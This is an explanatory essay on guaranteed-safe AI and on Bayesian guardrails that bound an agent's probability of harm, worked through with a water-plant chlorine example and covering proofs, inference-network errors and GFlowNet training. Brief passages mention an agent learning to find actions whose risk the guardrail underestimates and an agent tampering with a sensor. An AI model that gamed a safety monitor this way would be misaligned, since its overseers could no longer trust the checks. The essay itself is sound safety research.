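| 8 | Also calculates how much remains uncovered after a limited time |
| 9 | Proves an upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | Does so with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

World models are rated on a separate scale. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have audited the whole model, and at level 4 it comes with a proof that it is a sound simplification of basic physical laws. A level 9 verifier combined with a level 1 world model would prove something about the simulator, but the regulator would have little reason to think it was true of the plant.

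### Can proofs reach the physical world?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that strong guarantees about the physical effects of AI are not achievable in the near term. For example, engineers used a formal verification tool to rule out certain faults in the landing software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

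Biology is much harder to model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes of a very simple cell's life. Dickson thinks that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating a whole human body for years. That simulation would also have to start from detailed measurements of the body, and mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because the developer then has to convince everyone that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

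Supporters reply that Dickson overstates what they propose. Martinez Suñé points out that Guaranteed Safe AI does not require a failure rate of 0%, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm. A commenter on Dickson's post says that the proposals for DNA machines include much narrower guarantees, such as a proof that a machine cannot make any of the pathogens on a list. That correction is fair, but Dickson's objection still applies fully to the DNA-screening system that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, because that system would have to judge any sequence.

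The best reply is that a model can be reliable without being exact. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls such a model a *sound overapproximation*: it allows everything that could really happen, and perhaps some things that couldn't. The inequality in the SMT example is a model of this kind. It limits the tap concentration to at most 0.6 times the dose plus 0.5, which is 3.5 at a dose of 5. As long as the inequality is true, nobody needs to know the exact temperature or demand. Even if the real multiplier were 0.7, the concentration at that dose would not exceed the limit of 4.

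Critics doubt that anyone can find such bounds for harder problems. One commenter on LessWrong called the idea "risible", and another reader asked how anyone would overapproximate human psychology. I think that question is very hard to answer, because a bound loose enough to cover everything a person might do could be too loose to prove anything useful. Ammann's own example is a table-tennis robot trained in simulation. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but it had no certified limit on its error, so the example doesn't show whether such bounds can be found.

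Ammann would also monitor the system while it runs. If the tap readings violated the inequality, the plant could switch to a simpler, more cautious controller. The LessWrong critic likes monitoring but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This seems wrong to me because the guarantee depends on the model being accurate, which monitoring tests. But monitoring helps only if the sensors work and the operators have time to respond, which is more likely with chlorine than with a newly synthesized virus.

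Steve Omohundro, another supporter, argues in the comments on Dickson's post that people can design systems to be easy to verify, and that physicists already know the laws governing everyday matter. Other commenters reply that engineers rarely derive their models from those laws and can't even predict in detail how water freezes without experiments.

Omohundro also cited a forecast that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. That forecast has held up well, but Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs and thought modeling and measurement would remain the harder part.

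Dickson's last objection is that a regulator can check a proof about a machine and still not know whether the machine in use is the one the proof describes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building systems from verified parts that reveal tampering, but until such parts are common, someone has to inspect the equipment. Inspection is reasonable to request at a water plant but much harder to arrange for an AI service that people reach over the internet.

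An inspection might also reveal whether the flow meter is accurate. If the real flow is a third lower than the reading, the same chlorine goes into two-thirds of the water, and the multiplier in the inequality rises from 0.6 to 0.9. A dose of 5 could then produce a concentration of 5 at the tap, even though the proof about the original model is still correct. The developer could use 0.9 to cover both possibilities, but then it could prove safety only for doses up to about 3.88. To justify a higher dose, the developer would need evidence that the meter is probably accurate, and the regulator would have to decide how much to trust that evidence.

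## How a bound on harm is computed from a posterior

If the water plant's flow meter might be inaccurate, the regulator could ask for a bound on harm that accounts for this uncertainty. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to compute such a bound from a posterior. A guardrail could then use the bound, instead of an average over theories, to decide which actions to block.

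### How an average can hide a danger

Suppose there are three theories about the meter, each with a prior of 1/3. The table below gives the posterior of each theory after a few weeks of tap samples, and the probability under that theory that raising the chlorine dose causes harm.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the meter is accurate | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
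| B: it reads somewhat too high | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| C: it reads far too high | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.006 |

The products add up to 0.0087, the same average probability of harm as in the earlier example with two theories. But if C is true, the real probability is 0.6, about 69 times the average.

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' predictions, the majority can outvote a correct warning. The committee could instead act on its most pessimistic member's prediction, since the true probability of harm cannot be higher than the one that member predicts.

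The most pessimistic prediction among the three theories is 0.6. A longer list will nearly always include some theory under which an action is disastrous, so a rule based on the most pessimistic prediction would block almost everything. The guardrail therefore has to exclude implausible theories without discarding the true one.

### Independent data

Proposition 3.3 covers the simpler case of independent draws from one fixed distribution. It also assumes that the list of theories is finite or countable, that no two make the same predictions, and that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm it predicts, as in the last column of the table, and picks the theory with the largest product. With probability 1, there is some number of observations *N* after which the chosen theory's probability of harm is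 always at least as high as the true probability.

The proof relies on a classical theorem that the true theory's posterior eventually becomes and remains the largest. After that, another theory's product of posterior and probability of harm can match or exceed the true theory's only if its probability of harm is at least as high. For the plant, the rule selects C, so the bound is 0.6.

But nobody knows *N*. Each observation adds, on average, a fixed amount to the logarithm of the ratio of the true theory's posterior to a rival's. This amount is the *relative entropy* between the two theories, which measures how differently they predict the data. If half of all tap samples are really "high" and a rival theory predicts 60%, the amount is about 0.02. At that rate, moving from even odds to 100 to 1 in favor of the true theory takes roughly 225 samples. Theories with more similar predictions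 take more samples to distinguish.

The plant's samples aren't independent anyway. Operators change the dose in response to earlier samples, and demand for water changes with the seasons.

### Data that depend on earlier actions

For dependent data, the true theory's posterior may never approach 1. Proposition 4.2 guarantees only that, for any δ between 0 and 1, this posterior has probability at least 1 − δ of never falling below δ times the theory's prior.

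The proof uses how the inverse of that posterior changes with each sample. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.5, so the inverse is 2, and a single rival has the other 0.5. The next sample is high with probability 0.5 under the true theory and 0.9 under the rival. A high sample would lower the true theory's posterior to about 0.36 and raise the inverse to 2.8. A low sample would raise the posterior to about 0.83 and lower the inverse to 1.2. The true theory gives the actual probabilities, so both outcomes are equally likely and the expected inverse is 0.5 × 2.8 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 2, the same as its current value.

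The same thing happens with any number of theories. Let p(z) be the probability of observation z under the true theory, and m(z) its average probability over all theories, weighted by their posteriors. When z is observed, Bayes' rule multiplies the inverse of the true theory's posterior by m(z)/p(z). The expected value of this factor is the sum of p(z) × m(z)/p(z) over every z that is possible under the true theory. This equals the sum of m(z) over those observations, which is at most 1. The expected next value of the inverse posterior is therefore never above its present value, and a quantity with this property is called a *supermartingale*.

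Bengio and colleagues compare a supermartingale to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. If such a stock had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its current price, an investor could buy it, sell if it reached that price, and make money on average. *Ville's inequality* is the general result that a supermartingale that is never negative has at most a 1/*k* chance of ever reaching *k* times its starting value. Setting *k* to 1/δ gives Proposition 4.2.

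The guardrail can now discard theories with very low posteriors. To build the *plausible set*, written I^α, it ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The proof would also work with a plain cutoff at α, but the set would be empty if every theory's posterior were below α.

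Proposition 4.5 then gives the bound. If α < δ × P(true theory), where P is the prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds at every time and for every proposed action:

P(harm | true theory, data) ≤ the largest P(harm | theory, data) among theories in I^α

For the plant, suppose α is 0.05. Theory B stays in the set because 0.09 is more than 0.05 × 0.99, but C drops out because 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1. The bound is therefore 0.02. Since the prior of the true theory is 1/3, δ must be above 0.15, so the confidence is just under 85%. If α is 0.01 instead, C just qualifies, so the bound rises to 0.6 and the confidence to just under 97%.

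The developer has to choose α before seeing the data. Otherwise it could pick 0.011, which excludes C and gives a bound of 0.02 with an apparent confidence of nearly 97%.

The confidence in the bound matters as much as the bound itself. If the guardrail allows an action with a bound of 0.02, and the bound has up to a 15% chance of being wrong, the regulator can conclude only that the overall probability of harm is at most about 0.17, which is a poor guarantee for drinking water. To keep that probability below 1 in 1,000, δ would have to be below 0.001 and α below about 0.0003, and C would stay in the set until its posterior had fallen about thirtyfold.

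### What the prior does

To set α, the developer needs the prior of the true theory, but it doesn't know which theory is true. This didn't matter for the plant, where all three priors were equal, but it matters a great deal on a long list. If the true theory has a prior of one in a million and the regulator wants 95% confidence, α has to be below 5 × 10⁻⁸. The plausible set then includes every theory with a posterior above one in 20 million, and the bound comes from whichever of them gives harm the highest probability.

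The true theory's prior could easily be much lower than that. If the prior halves with each additional bit of program length, a theory that takes 1,000 bits (about 125 characters) to write down has a prior of around 10⁻³⁰¹.

The plausible set comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). Their program imitates a person and requests help from that person when plausible models of the person's behavior disagree. They suggest setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior of the true model, and say that this prior "will have to be estimated".

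If the data can tell the theories apart, the amount of data needed grows slowly as α shrinks. In the example with high tap samples, the rival's posterior falls from even odds to below 0.05 after about 150 samples and to below 5 × 10⁻⁸ after about 820, so an α that is a million times smaller needs only about five and a half times as much data.

A simulation by Cohen and colleagues supports this. Their program learned to choose restaurants for a travel agency's three fussy clients by imitating an employee. It considered about half a million models of the employee, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, out of roughly 12,300 requests, and no client ever left. However, the true model was among those it considered, and the program could learn more about the clients' tastes from every request.

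Data can't rule out a theory that matches the truth on everything observed so far and differs only about a new action. Suppose the plant has never used a dose above 5. A second theory might be identical to theory A except that it predicts a disaster at any dose above 5. Both theories fit every sample equally well, so only the prior can make the second one implausible. Bengio similarly notes in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that even infinite observations can fail to rule out all but one causal model if the data don't cover every possible intervention.

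*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) uses a rule that avoids estimating the true theory's prior. The rule keeps each theory whose posterior is more than δ times its own prior. By the supermartingale argument, the true theory stays in this set forever with probability at least 1 − δ, for any prior above zero. For the plant, with δ at 0.15, the rule keeps A and B and gives the same bound of 0.02.

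Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found that even a very inaccurate prior only makes the set wider. But they were estimating quantities like the number of green balls in an urn of 1,000, where the list contains no bizarre theories. Their rule would work badly for a guardrail that considers every possible computer program. The theory that doses above 5 cause disaster has predicted the data as well as A, so its posterior is higher than its prior, however small the prior was. The rule would therefore keep it, and the bound for a dose of 5.1 would be close to 1. A developer who wants to try anything new has to rely on the prior to dismiss such theories, and the regulator has to decide whether that prior is reasonable.

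### When the true theory is missing

All of these theorems assume that the true theory is on the list. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise with an example that amounts to tossing a fair coin. Suppose the prior is split evenly between two theories, one that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and one that it lands heads 40% of the time. After 55 heads and 45 tails, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the posterior of the 60% theory is about 98%. As the tosses continue, the posterior switches infinitely often between near-certainty in one wrong theory and near-certainty in the other.

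Any theory of a real water plant is probably at least slightly wrong. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues say that the posterior would concentrate on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, where closeness depends on how well a theory predicts the data. The posterior could therefore favor a theory that predicts ordinary tap samples better than any other on the list but badly underestimates the risk of a rare overdose.

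The plant might also fail to record harm. While the chlorine sensor works, the theory "harm means too much chlorine in the water" and the theory "harm means a high sensor reading" fit the data equally well. If the sensor breaks, the data will favor the second theory, which is wrong. Bengio and colleagues show that, with a small enough α, both theories are likely to stay in the plausible set until the sensor first fails. If the first theory also counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail could block an agent's first attempt at tampering.

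### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated *bandit*, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several "arms", each with its own random reward. The agent had 10 arms to choose from and up to 25 steps per episode. Each arm had 10 features that were either on or off, and so did a hidden list. An arm's average reward was the number of features that were on in both the arm and the list. The agent treated each of the 1,024 possible lists as a theory, gave them all equal priors, and updated their posteriors after every reward.

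If a reward exceeded a certain limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The most rewarding arms were therefore also the most dangerous. Each guardrail blocked arms whose estimated probability of an explosion was above a threshold, and if it blocked every arm the episode ended too. These were the results over 10,000 episodes:

| Guardrail | Deaths and reward |
|---|---|
| True probability of harm, which a real guardrail wouldn't know | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
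| Average over the posterior | No deaths at low thresholds; many at higher ones, usually with less reward than the guardrail that knew the truth |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | Few arms blocked and many deaths, but more reward up to a point |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | Almost every arm blocked, with few deaths and little reward |
| Proposition 3.3 | About as cautious as Proposition 4.5 with a low α |

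With α in the middle of its range, the bound from Proposition 4.5 did about as well as the plain average, and sometimes led to more deaths and less reward. This is weak evidence against taking a maximum, because the computer drew each hidden list from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior, which made the average correct in the long run. A maximum should help most when the prior is misleading, and the experiment didn't test that.

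Proposition 4.5 guaranteed very little at most values of α, because each theory had a prior of 1/1,024. It gives no assurance unless α is below about 0.001, and 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005. In practice, the bound was at or above the true probability much more often than guaranteed, mainly because of the safer arms. For arms with a true probability of 0.5, a large α usually made the bound too low.

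With a threshold of 0.1, agents often died even when the guardrail used the true probability of harm, because small risks add up. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of dying. If the plant's guardrail allowed a risk of 0.02 every night, the probability of harm over 30 nights could reach about 45%. In their July 2026 paper on the Predictor, Bengio and colleagues treat a limit on accumulated risk as a separate condition that someone has to check or assume. They suggest giving the whole deployment a risk budget and dividing it among the individual decisions.

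### The theorem and its premises

The proofs of these propositions are short, and an expert could write them in Lean for a kernel to check. The regulator would then know that the bound follows from its premises. It would still need other evidence that the true theory is on the list, that α is small enough for that theory's prior, and that the posteriors and harm probabilities are exact.

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio describes the experiments as toy settings in which a computer can do the Bayesian calculations exactly. A real guardrail would use a neural network, whose posteriors would contain errors. Suppose the network gave C a posterior of 0.004 instead of 0.01 and added the difference to B's. With α at 0.01, C would drop out of the plausible set and the bound would fall from 0.6 to 0.02. The average would fall only from 0.0087 to about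 0.005. The bound is meant to be more cautious than the average, but it can be much more sensitive to small errors in small posteriors.

An obvious criticism is that the paper assumes the hardest part, an accurate posterior over a rich list of theories that includes the true one. Bengio and colleagues present their results as a template for later work and list six open problems.

The guardrail can be too cautious because, even with unlimited data, some simple theory may still wrongly predict harm from a safe action. One proposed remedy is to have a human mentor demonstrate safe behavior to the agent, which would give the guardrail evidence against such theories.

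Computing the bound poses two more problems. Someone has to find an efficient way to estimate the posterior, and the guardrail has to find the most alarming plausible theory each time the agent proposes an action. Bengio and colleagues hope that trained networks can do both, but acknowledge that approximating the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior. The guardrail in the July 2026 design doesn't attempt this search and instead uses the Predictor's own estimate of harm. That estimate approximates the average over theories, so a correct theory with a low posterior probability could again have little influence on the result. The design uses a conservative threshold to allow for errors in the estimate.

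The fourth problem is that a complete theory of a system such as a water plant may be too large to use. People manage with partial accounts of what could go wrong, such as "the meter is reading high and the tank is nearly empty". A bound based on such accounts might also not require the list to include a theory that is right about everything.

The fifth question is how to assign a probability to harm when harm is defined in ordinary language. One could treat each reasonable interpretation of the definition as part of a theory, so that the guardrail also accounts for the more cautious interpretations. But if every conceivable definition of harm were included, almost any action would count as harmful under at least one of them.

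The last problem is how to correct the bound for the network's mistakes. Random errors matter, but a more serious concern is that an agent trying to get its actions approved might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

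## How a network learns to estimate a posterior, and the errors that remain

The bound on harm from raising the chlorine dose requires a posterior for each theory about the flow meter. With three theories, these are easy to work out by hand. Suppose the tap samples had a probability of 0.27 under A, 0.027 under B and 0.003 under C. Multiplying each by its prior of 1/3 gives scores of 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001. Dividing each score by their total, 0.1, gives posteriors of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01.

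The total is P(data) in Bayes' rule, which statisticians call the *evidence*. When the list of theories is long, the total is the main obstacle, because computing it requires scoring every theory. Suppose the plant has 60 pumps, valves and meters in all, each either working or faulty. There are 2⁶⁰ combinations, and a computer scoring a billion per second would need more than 36 years to get through them.

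Even a single score can be hard to compute, because a theory usually leaves many details open and the score has to average over them. Bengio and colleagues use the example of wet grass in their 2025 paper on Scientist AI. It is fairly easy to estimate how likely the grass is to be wet if it is raining, but to estimate how likely rain is when the grass is wet, you have to consider snow, sleet, sprinklers and everything else that could have wet it.

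An older way around the problem is Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which a program moves randomly from theory to theory and spends time on each in proportion to its posterior probability. It can be very slow, and it can stay near one good theory for so long that it misses the others. Bengio and colleagues prefer *amortized inference*, which means training one neural network with a large amount of computation, then using it to answer each new question quickly.

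### A small error with a large effect

Suppose such a network reports 0.905 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.005 for C. By the usual measures this is excellent. The *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.005. The *KL divergence*, another name for relative entropy, from an estimate q to the true posterior p is the sum of q × ln(q/p) over all theories. Here it is

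0.905 × ln(0.905/0.9) + 0.09 × ln(0.09/0.09) + 0.005 × ln(0.005/0.01) ≈ 0.0015

The unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms. A perfect estimate would have a divergence of 0.

Yet with α at 0.01, even this error drops C from the plausible set, so the bound on harm falls from 0.6 to 0.02. The average over theories also falls, from 0.0087 to 0.0057, which changes the result of the log-odds guardrail in the July 2026 design. If leaving the dose alone has a 0.005 chance of harm, the predicted increase in log-odds shrinks from 0.56 to 0.13, so a threshold of 0.5 no longer blocks the action.

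This is an extreme case because C is right at the cutoff. A developer who knew that the network never understates a posterior by more than a factor of two could set α to 0.005 and keep C. But a small KL divergence barely constrains the ratio between the true and estimated posteriors of an improbable theory. If the network left C out entirely and divided its weight between A and B in proportion to their posteriors, the divergence would be only 0.01.

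A worse estimate can even be safer. If the network's estimates were 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03, the KL divergence would be about 0.019, twelve times as high as before, but C would stay in the plausible set and the bound would still be 0.6. The simplest estimate that Bengio and colleagues mention in their paper on harm bounds puts all its weight on the most probable theory. For the plant, that theory is A, so the bound would be 0.001.

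### Variational inference

Training has to bring the network's estimate close to a posterior that nobody can compute. *Variational inference* does this by maximizing a quantity called the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO:

ELBO(q) = sum over theories of q(theory) × ln[P(data, theory) / q(theory)]

Here P(data, theory) is the theory's score, which is its prior times the probability of the data under that theory. The formula doesn't contain the evidence, and a program can estimate the sum by drawing theories from q and scoring only those.

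The score also equals the theory's posterior times the evidence. Substituting this into the formula and rearranging gives

ln P(data) − ELBO(q) = KL(q ‖ posterior)

The evidence doesn't depend on the network, so any change that raises the ELBO lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. The divergence is never negative and reaches 0 only when q is the posterior. The training loss is the negative ELBO.

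For the plant, the log of the evidence is ln 0.1, or −2.3026. The ELBO of the slightly wrong network is −2.3041, and the difference is the error of 0.0015 from before. With a long list of theories, though, the evidence is a sum too large to compute, so the developer's training log would contain only the −2.3041. Nobody can tell from that number alone whether the error is 0.0015 or 0.5.

### The approximation gap and the amortization gap

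Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split this error into two parts. A network usually outputs distributions of some convenient family. Let q* be the member of that family closest to the posterior for one particular set of data. Then

ln P(data) − ELBO(q) = [ln P(data) − ELBO(q*)] + [ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q)]

The first bracket is the *approximation gap*, the error that remains even with the best member of the family. The second is the *amortization gap*, the further error from using one shared network for every dataset instead of finding q* separately for each.

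An approximation gap can hide a danger completely. Suppose the samples show that either the flow meter reads high or the chlorine stock is stronger than its label, but not both, and the two explanations are equally probable. A common choice of family treats the two faults as independent. Any member that leaves both faults in doubt gives some weight to "both" or "neither", which the data have ruled out, so its KL divergence is infinite. The best member of the family gives one explanation a probability of 1 and the other 0, with a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the network would report near-certainty about one of two equally probable explanations.

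The amortization gap arises when the developer uses the same network for many plants, perhaps a thousand, because an adjustment that suits one plant can make the answers for another slightly worse.

Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps in variational autoencoders, models in which a hidden code generates an image and a network estimates which codes could have produced a given image. They needed the log of the evidence for this, so they estimated it with two expensive sampling methods and took the higher result. The more thorough method ran 100 chains of 10,000 steps. They also searched for q* separately for each image, using 1,000 images from each of the first two sets below and 100 from the third. The gaps are averages in nats:

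| Images | Simple family: approximation | Simple family: amortization | Flexible family: approximation | Flexible family: amortization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| CIFAR-10, simplified (photographs) | 14.75 | 37.47 | 1.60 | 42.12 |

These are old results on small networks, but the smallest gap in the table is more than a hundred times the 0.01-nat error from leaving theory C out of the plant example altogether. On the harder images, most of the error came from amortization, and a more flexible family didn't reduce that part. With the simple family, a larger network reduced the amortization gap from 1.34 to 1.11 on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST.

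The approximation gaps in the table are also smaller than they would be for an arbitrary model, because an autoencoder trains the image model and the inference network together, and the model learns posteriors that the chosen family can fit. When Cremer and colleagues fitted the simple family to an MNIST model trained with the flexible family, the approximation gap was 24.6 nats instead of 1.43. Training a network to describe a water plant does not change the plant or make its posteriors easier to fit.

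A bigger network can also overfit. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an inference network with too much capacity generalizes worse to new data, and that limiting its capacity can improve results.

### When one network can match separate fits

Margossian and Blei worked out in *Amortized Variational Inference* (2023) when the amortization gap can close completely. They considered models with one hidden quantity per observation, and networks that estimate each hidden quantity from its own observation. In general, the gap can close only for what they call simple hierarchical models, where the hidden quantities are independent once a set of shared parameters is fixed. A thousand plants with unrelated meters, all sampled with the same type of test kit, would fit that description.

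A single meter that drifts from day to day would not, because today's error depends on yesterday's. This makes the model a *hidden Markov model*, in which every sample carries some information about every day's error, though some samples carry more than others. Margossian and Blei prove that for some such models no network, however large, can match separate fits if it uses only part of the data. A network given all the data matches them trivially, because it then amounts to a separate fit. For some intermediate models, a slightly larger input is enough. In one simulated time series, a small network matched the separate fits when it received the previous observation as well as the current one, while a much larger network with only the current one did not.

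Training may fail to close the amortization gap even where it can be closed. In one of their experiments, the result depended heavily on the network's random starting point, and some runs hadn't converged after 20,000 steps. Closing the gap would also only make the network match q*. The approximation gap would remain, so the network could still give a near-certain answer about the chlorine stock in the example above.

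### Learning from simulations

*Neural posterior estimation* avoids scoring theories. For the plant, a program would pick a theory at random from the prior, simulate tap samples under it, and give the network only the samples. The loss is −ln of the probability the network assigns to the picked theory. Over many rounds, the network learns how often each theory is the source of samples like these, which is the posterior.

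On average, this loss equals a constant plus KL(posterior ‖ q), with the two distributions in the opposite order from variational inference. The order matters for safety because if the network gives C a probability of zero, the loss is infinite the first time C generates the samples. In variational inference, the same omission adds only 0.01 nats to the loss.

That protection depends on C appearing in training. Among 100 simulations that produce samples like the plant's, C would be the source of one on average, and there is a 37% chance that it would be the source of none. The developer can run more simulations, but covering a theory with a posterior of one in a million would take millions of simulations for each kind of data.

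Unusual readings are a related problem. The loss is an average over all simulated samples, so if a pattern appears once in 10,000 simulations, an error of one nat on that pattern adds only 0.0001 to the loss. A plant about to overdose its water may well produce such a pattern. Bengio and colleagues argue that synthetic data help here because developers can deliberately simulate rare and dangerous situations, as makers of self-driving cars do. This works only for situations that somebody thinks to simulate.

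In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested how reliable such estimates are on seven problems, including a spreading infection, predators and prey, and the masses of two colliding black holes. They trained the estimators on between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. An estimator is well calibrated if the regions it labels 95% probable contain the true values in about 95% of new simulated cases, and overconfident if they contain them less often.

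Every method Hermans and colleagues tested was overconfident on at least one problem, and running many simulations didn't always prevent this. Amortized networks did better than methods that fit one data set at a time. Averaging five networks trained separately on the same data also helped consistently, though some of these averages were still overconfident. The problems had at most three unknown quantities, and Hermans and colleagues expected overconfidence to be similar or worse on larger ones. They also assumed that the simulator matched reality exactly, so a wrong model of the plant would add an error that these experiments didn't measure.

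Hermans and colleagues think that scientists should care less about exactness and more about avoiding overconfidence, because wrongly excluding a true value does more damage than failing to exclude a false one. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), which builds on their work, calls perfect approximation an unfeasible goal and avoiding overconfidence a more realistic one. Wrongly excluding the true theory is also the more damaging error for a guardrail that takes the worst plausible theory, as the estimate of 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03 illustrates. None of the training losses described here favors that estimate over the more accurate one that excludes C.

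### GFlowNets and trajectory balance

The 2025 Scientist AI paper proposes *generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets, as one way to train the system. A GFlowNet builds a theory in steps, perhaps adding one cause at a time. The process is like water flowing through branching pipes into tanks, one for each finished theory, with the network controlling how the water splits at each junction. If the amount in every tank equals that theory's score, each tank's share of the water is the theory's posterior, and the total, Z, is the evidence.

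The *trajectory balance* loss, which *Avoid What You Know* (2026) sets out, checks this along one complete path at a time:

loss(path) = ( ln[ Z × P_F(path) / (score × P_B(path)) ] )²

P_F is the probability that the network takes this path. P_B is the share of the theory's score assigned to this path, since several paths can lead to the same theory. The network also learns Z. If the loss is zero on every path, the network generates theories exactly in proportion to their posterior probabilities.

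For the plant, each theory can have a single path, so P_B is 1. With Z at 0.1 and the slightly wrong probabilities, the loss is about 0.00003 for A, zero for B and 0.48 for C. The large loss for C clearly shows the error, provided that training visits C. But if the network generates its own training examples, it picks C only once in 200 tries. A batch of 100 examples therefore has a 61% chance of containing no C, and the average loss of a batch without C is at most 0.00003.

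If the network has never generated C, it can set Z to 0.099 and give A and B probabilities of 10/11 and 1/11. The loss is then zero for both theories, so the training log shows no error.

Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*, noted that GFlowNets are guaranteed to sample correctly only if the loss is as low as possible over all states or trajectories, and that it was unclear how well they do with limited training. Several later papers address that question. *Convergences guarantees of GFlowNets* proves that the KL divergence to the target is at most the quantity that training minimizes. But a training run can only estimate that quantity from the paths it has tried.

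Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, make the dependence on those paths explicit. For trajectory balance, their bound amounts to

KL(q ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ q) ≤ c × √(coverage × average loss)

Here q is the network's distribution, p is the target, and c is the sum of the absolute differences between the network's path probabilities and the correct ones. The coverage factor is the largest ratio, over all paths, of a path's share of that sum to how often training visits the path. In the plant example, c is 0.01. Half of the error is on C, and training visits C 0.5% of the time, so the coverage factor is 100. The average loss is about 0.0024, which makes the bound 0.0049. The left side is actually 0.0035, so the bound is quite tight.

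If training never visits C, the coverage factor is infinite and the bound is useless. The developer also can't calculate the factor without knowing where the network is wrong, which requires the true posterior. Hu and colleagues say this distribution of errors is infeasible to obtain in practice. Poor coverage is also a realistic concern. In an example from *Avoid What You Know*, a GFlowNet that explored partly at random kept returning to a region it had already learned well and misrepresented other regions of high probability.

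To account for training that stops making progress, Hu and colleagues also prove that, after T training steps, the expected value of the left side is at most a constant times (ε + 1/√T). Taking four times as many steps halves the second term but doesn't change ε, which measures the imbalance that remains because no small adjustment of the network would reduce it. ε is zero for a table with a separate adjustable number for every choice, but such a table would be too large to store for a rich set of theories. For neural networks, Hu and colleagues say that their conditions, including adequate coverage, still need to be verified.

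Some networks can't represent the correct probabilities. In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) trained GFlowNets to choose between two graphs with target probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. They used a common type of network that can't distinguish the two steps leading to these graphs, so it gave each graph a probability of 0.5, and training never improved this. A modified network that also received a description of the resulting graph learned the correct probabilities. The theories in Scientist AI are also graphs, of causes and effects, but naming the variables would remove many of the symmetries that cause this failure.

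They also studied where imbalance does the most damage. An error near the start can be worse than one near the end, because it affects every theory beyond it. A network that sends too little flow to "the meter is faulty" at the first step will underestimate B, C and every other theory of that kind.

### Does more computing power solve the problem?

Bengio and colleagues expect that a network trained this way will always improve as it gets larger and trains more, and that in the limit its answers will converge to the correct probabilities. They reason that its target is a mathematical quantity, for which the developer can generate as many training examples as the budget permits, whereas a language model that imitates people can only be as accurate as its data allow.

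This argument is right about the target of training. The loss is exactly zero everywhere if and only if the network's distribution is the posterior. Bengio and colleagues discuss one exception: if a question assumes something impossible, such as a flow that is both above 10 and below 8, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer satisfies the training objective. Apart from such cases, a network can't reach zero loss by giving answers that people like, which is an advantage over training on human approval.

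The proofs do not establish that more computing power always helps. The network also needs an architecture that can represent the posterior, and training has to keep visiting the theories that matter. If neither condition is met, a developer can use ten times as much computing power and see the loss fall while C stays at zero.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the search problem in the same paper. They compare training to looking for all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter. The mountains you have found can help you guess where others might be, but unless you visit every spot there is "never any guarantee" that you have found them all. To partly address this, they propose giving the system every existing scientific theory to evaluate. For smaller errors, where the network has found the right mountain but not its exact shape, they suggest estimating how uncertain each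 prediction is and using a more cautious threshold.

Their design would also have a systematic error. The inference network may have to estimate how well each theory explains the data. If a theory's consequences are hard to compute, the network will tend to underestimate the probability that the theory assigns to the data, and will therefore give the theory too low a posterior. Bengio and colleagues regard this as largely useful, because it explains why a chemist uses approximate rules instead of quantum physics. But it could be dangerous for the plant. If C involves a complicated backflow through several valves, the network might dismiss C because it is hard to simulate, even though it fits the samples well.

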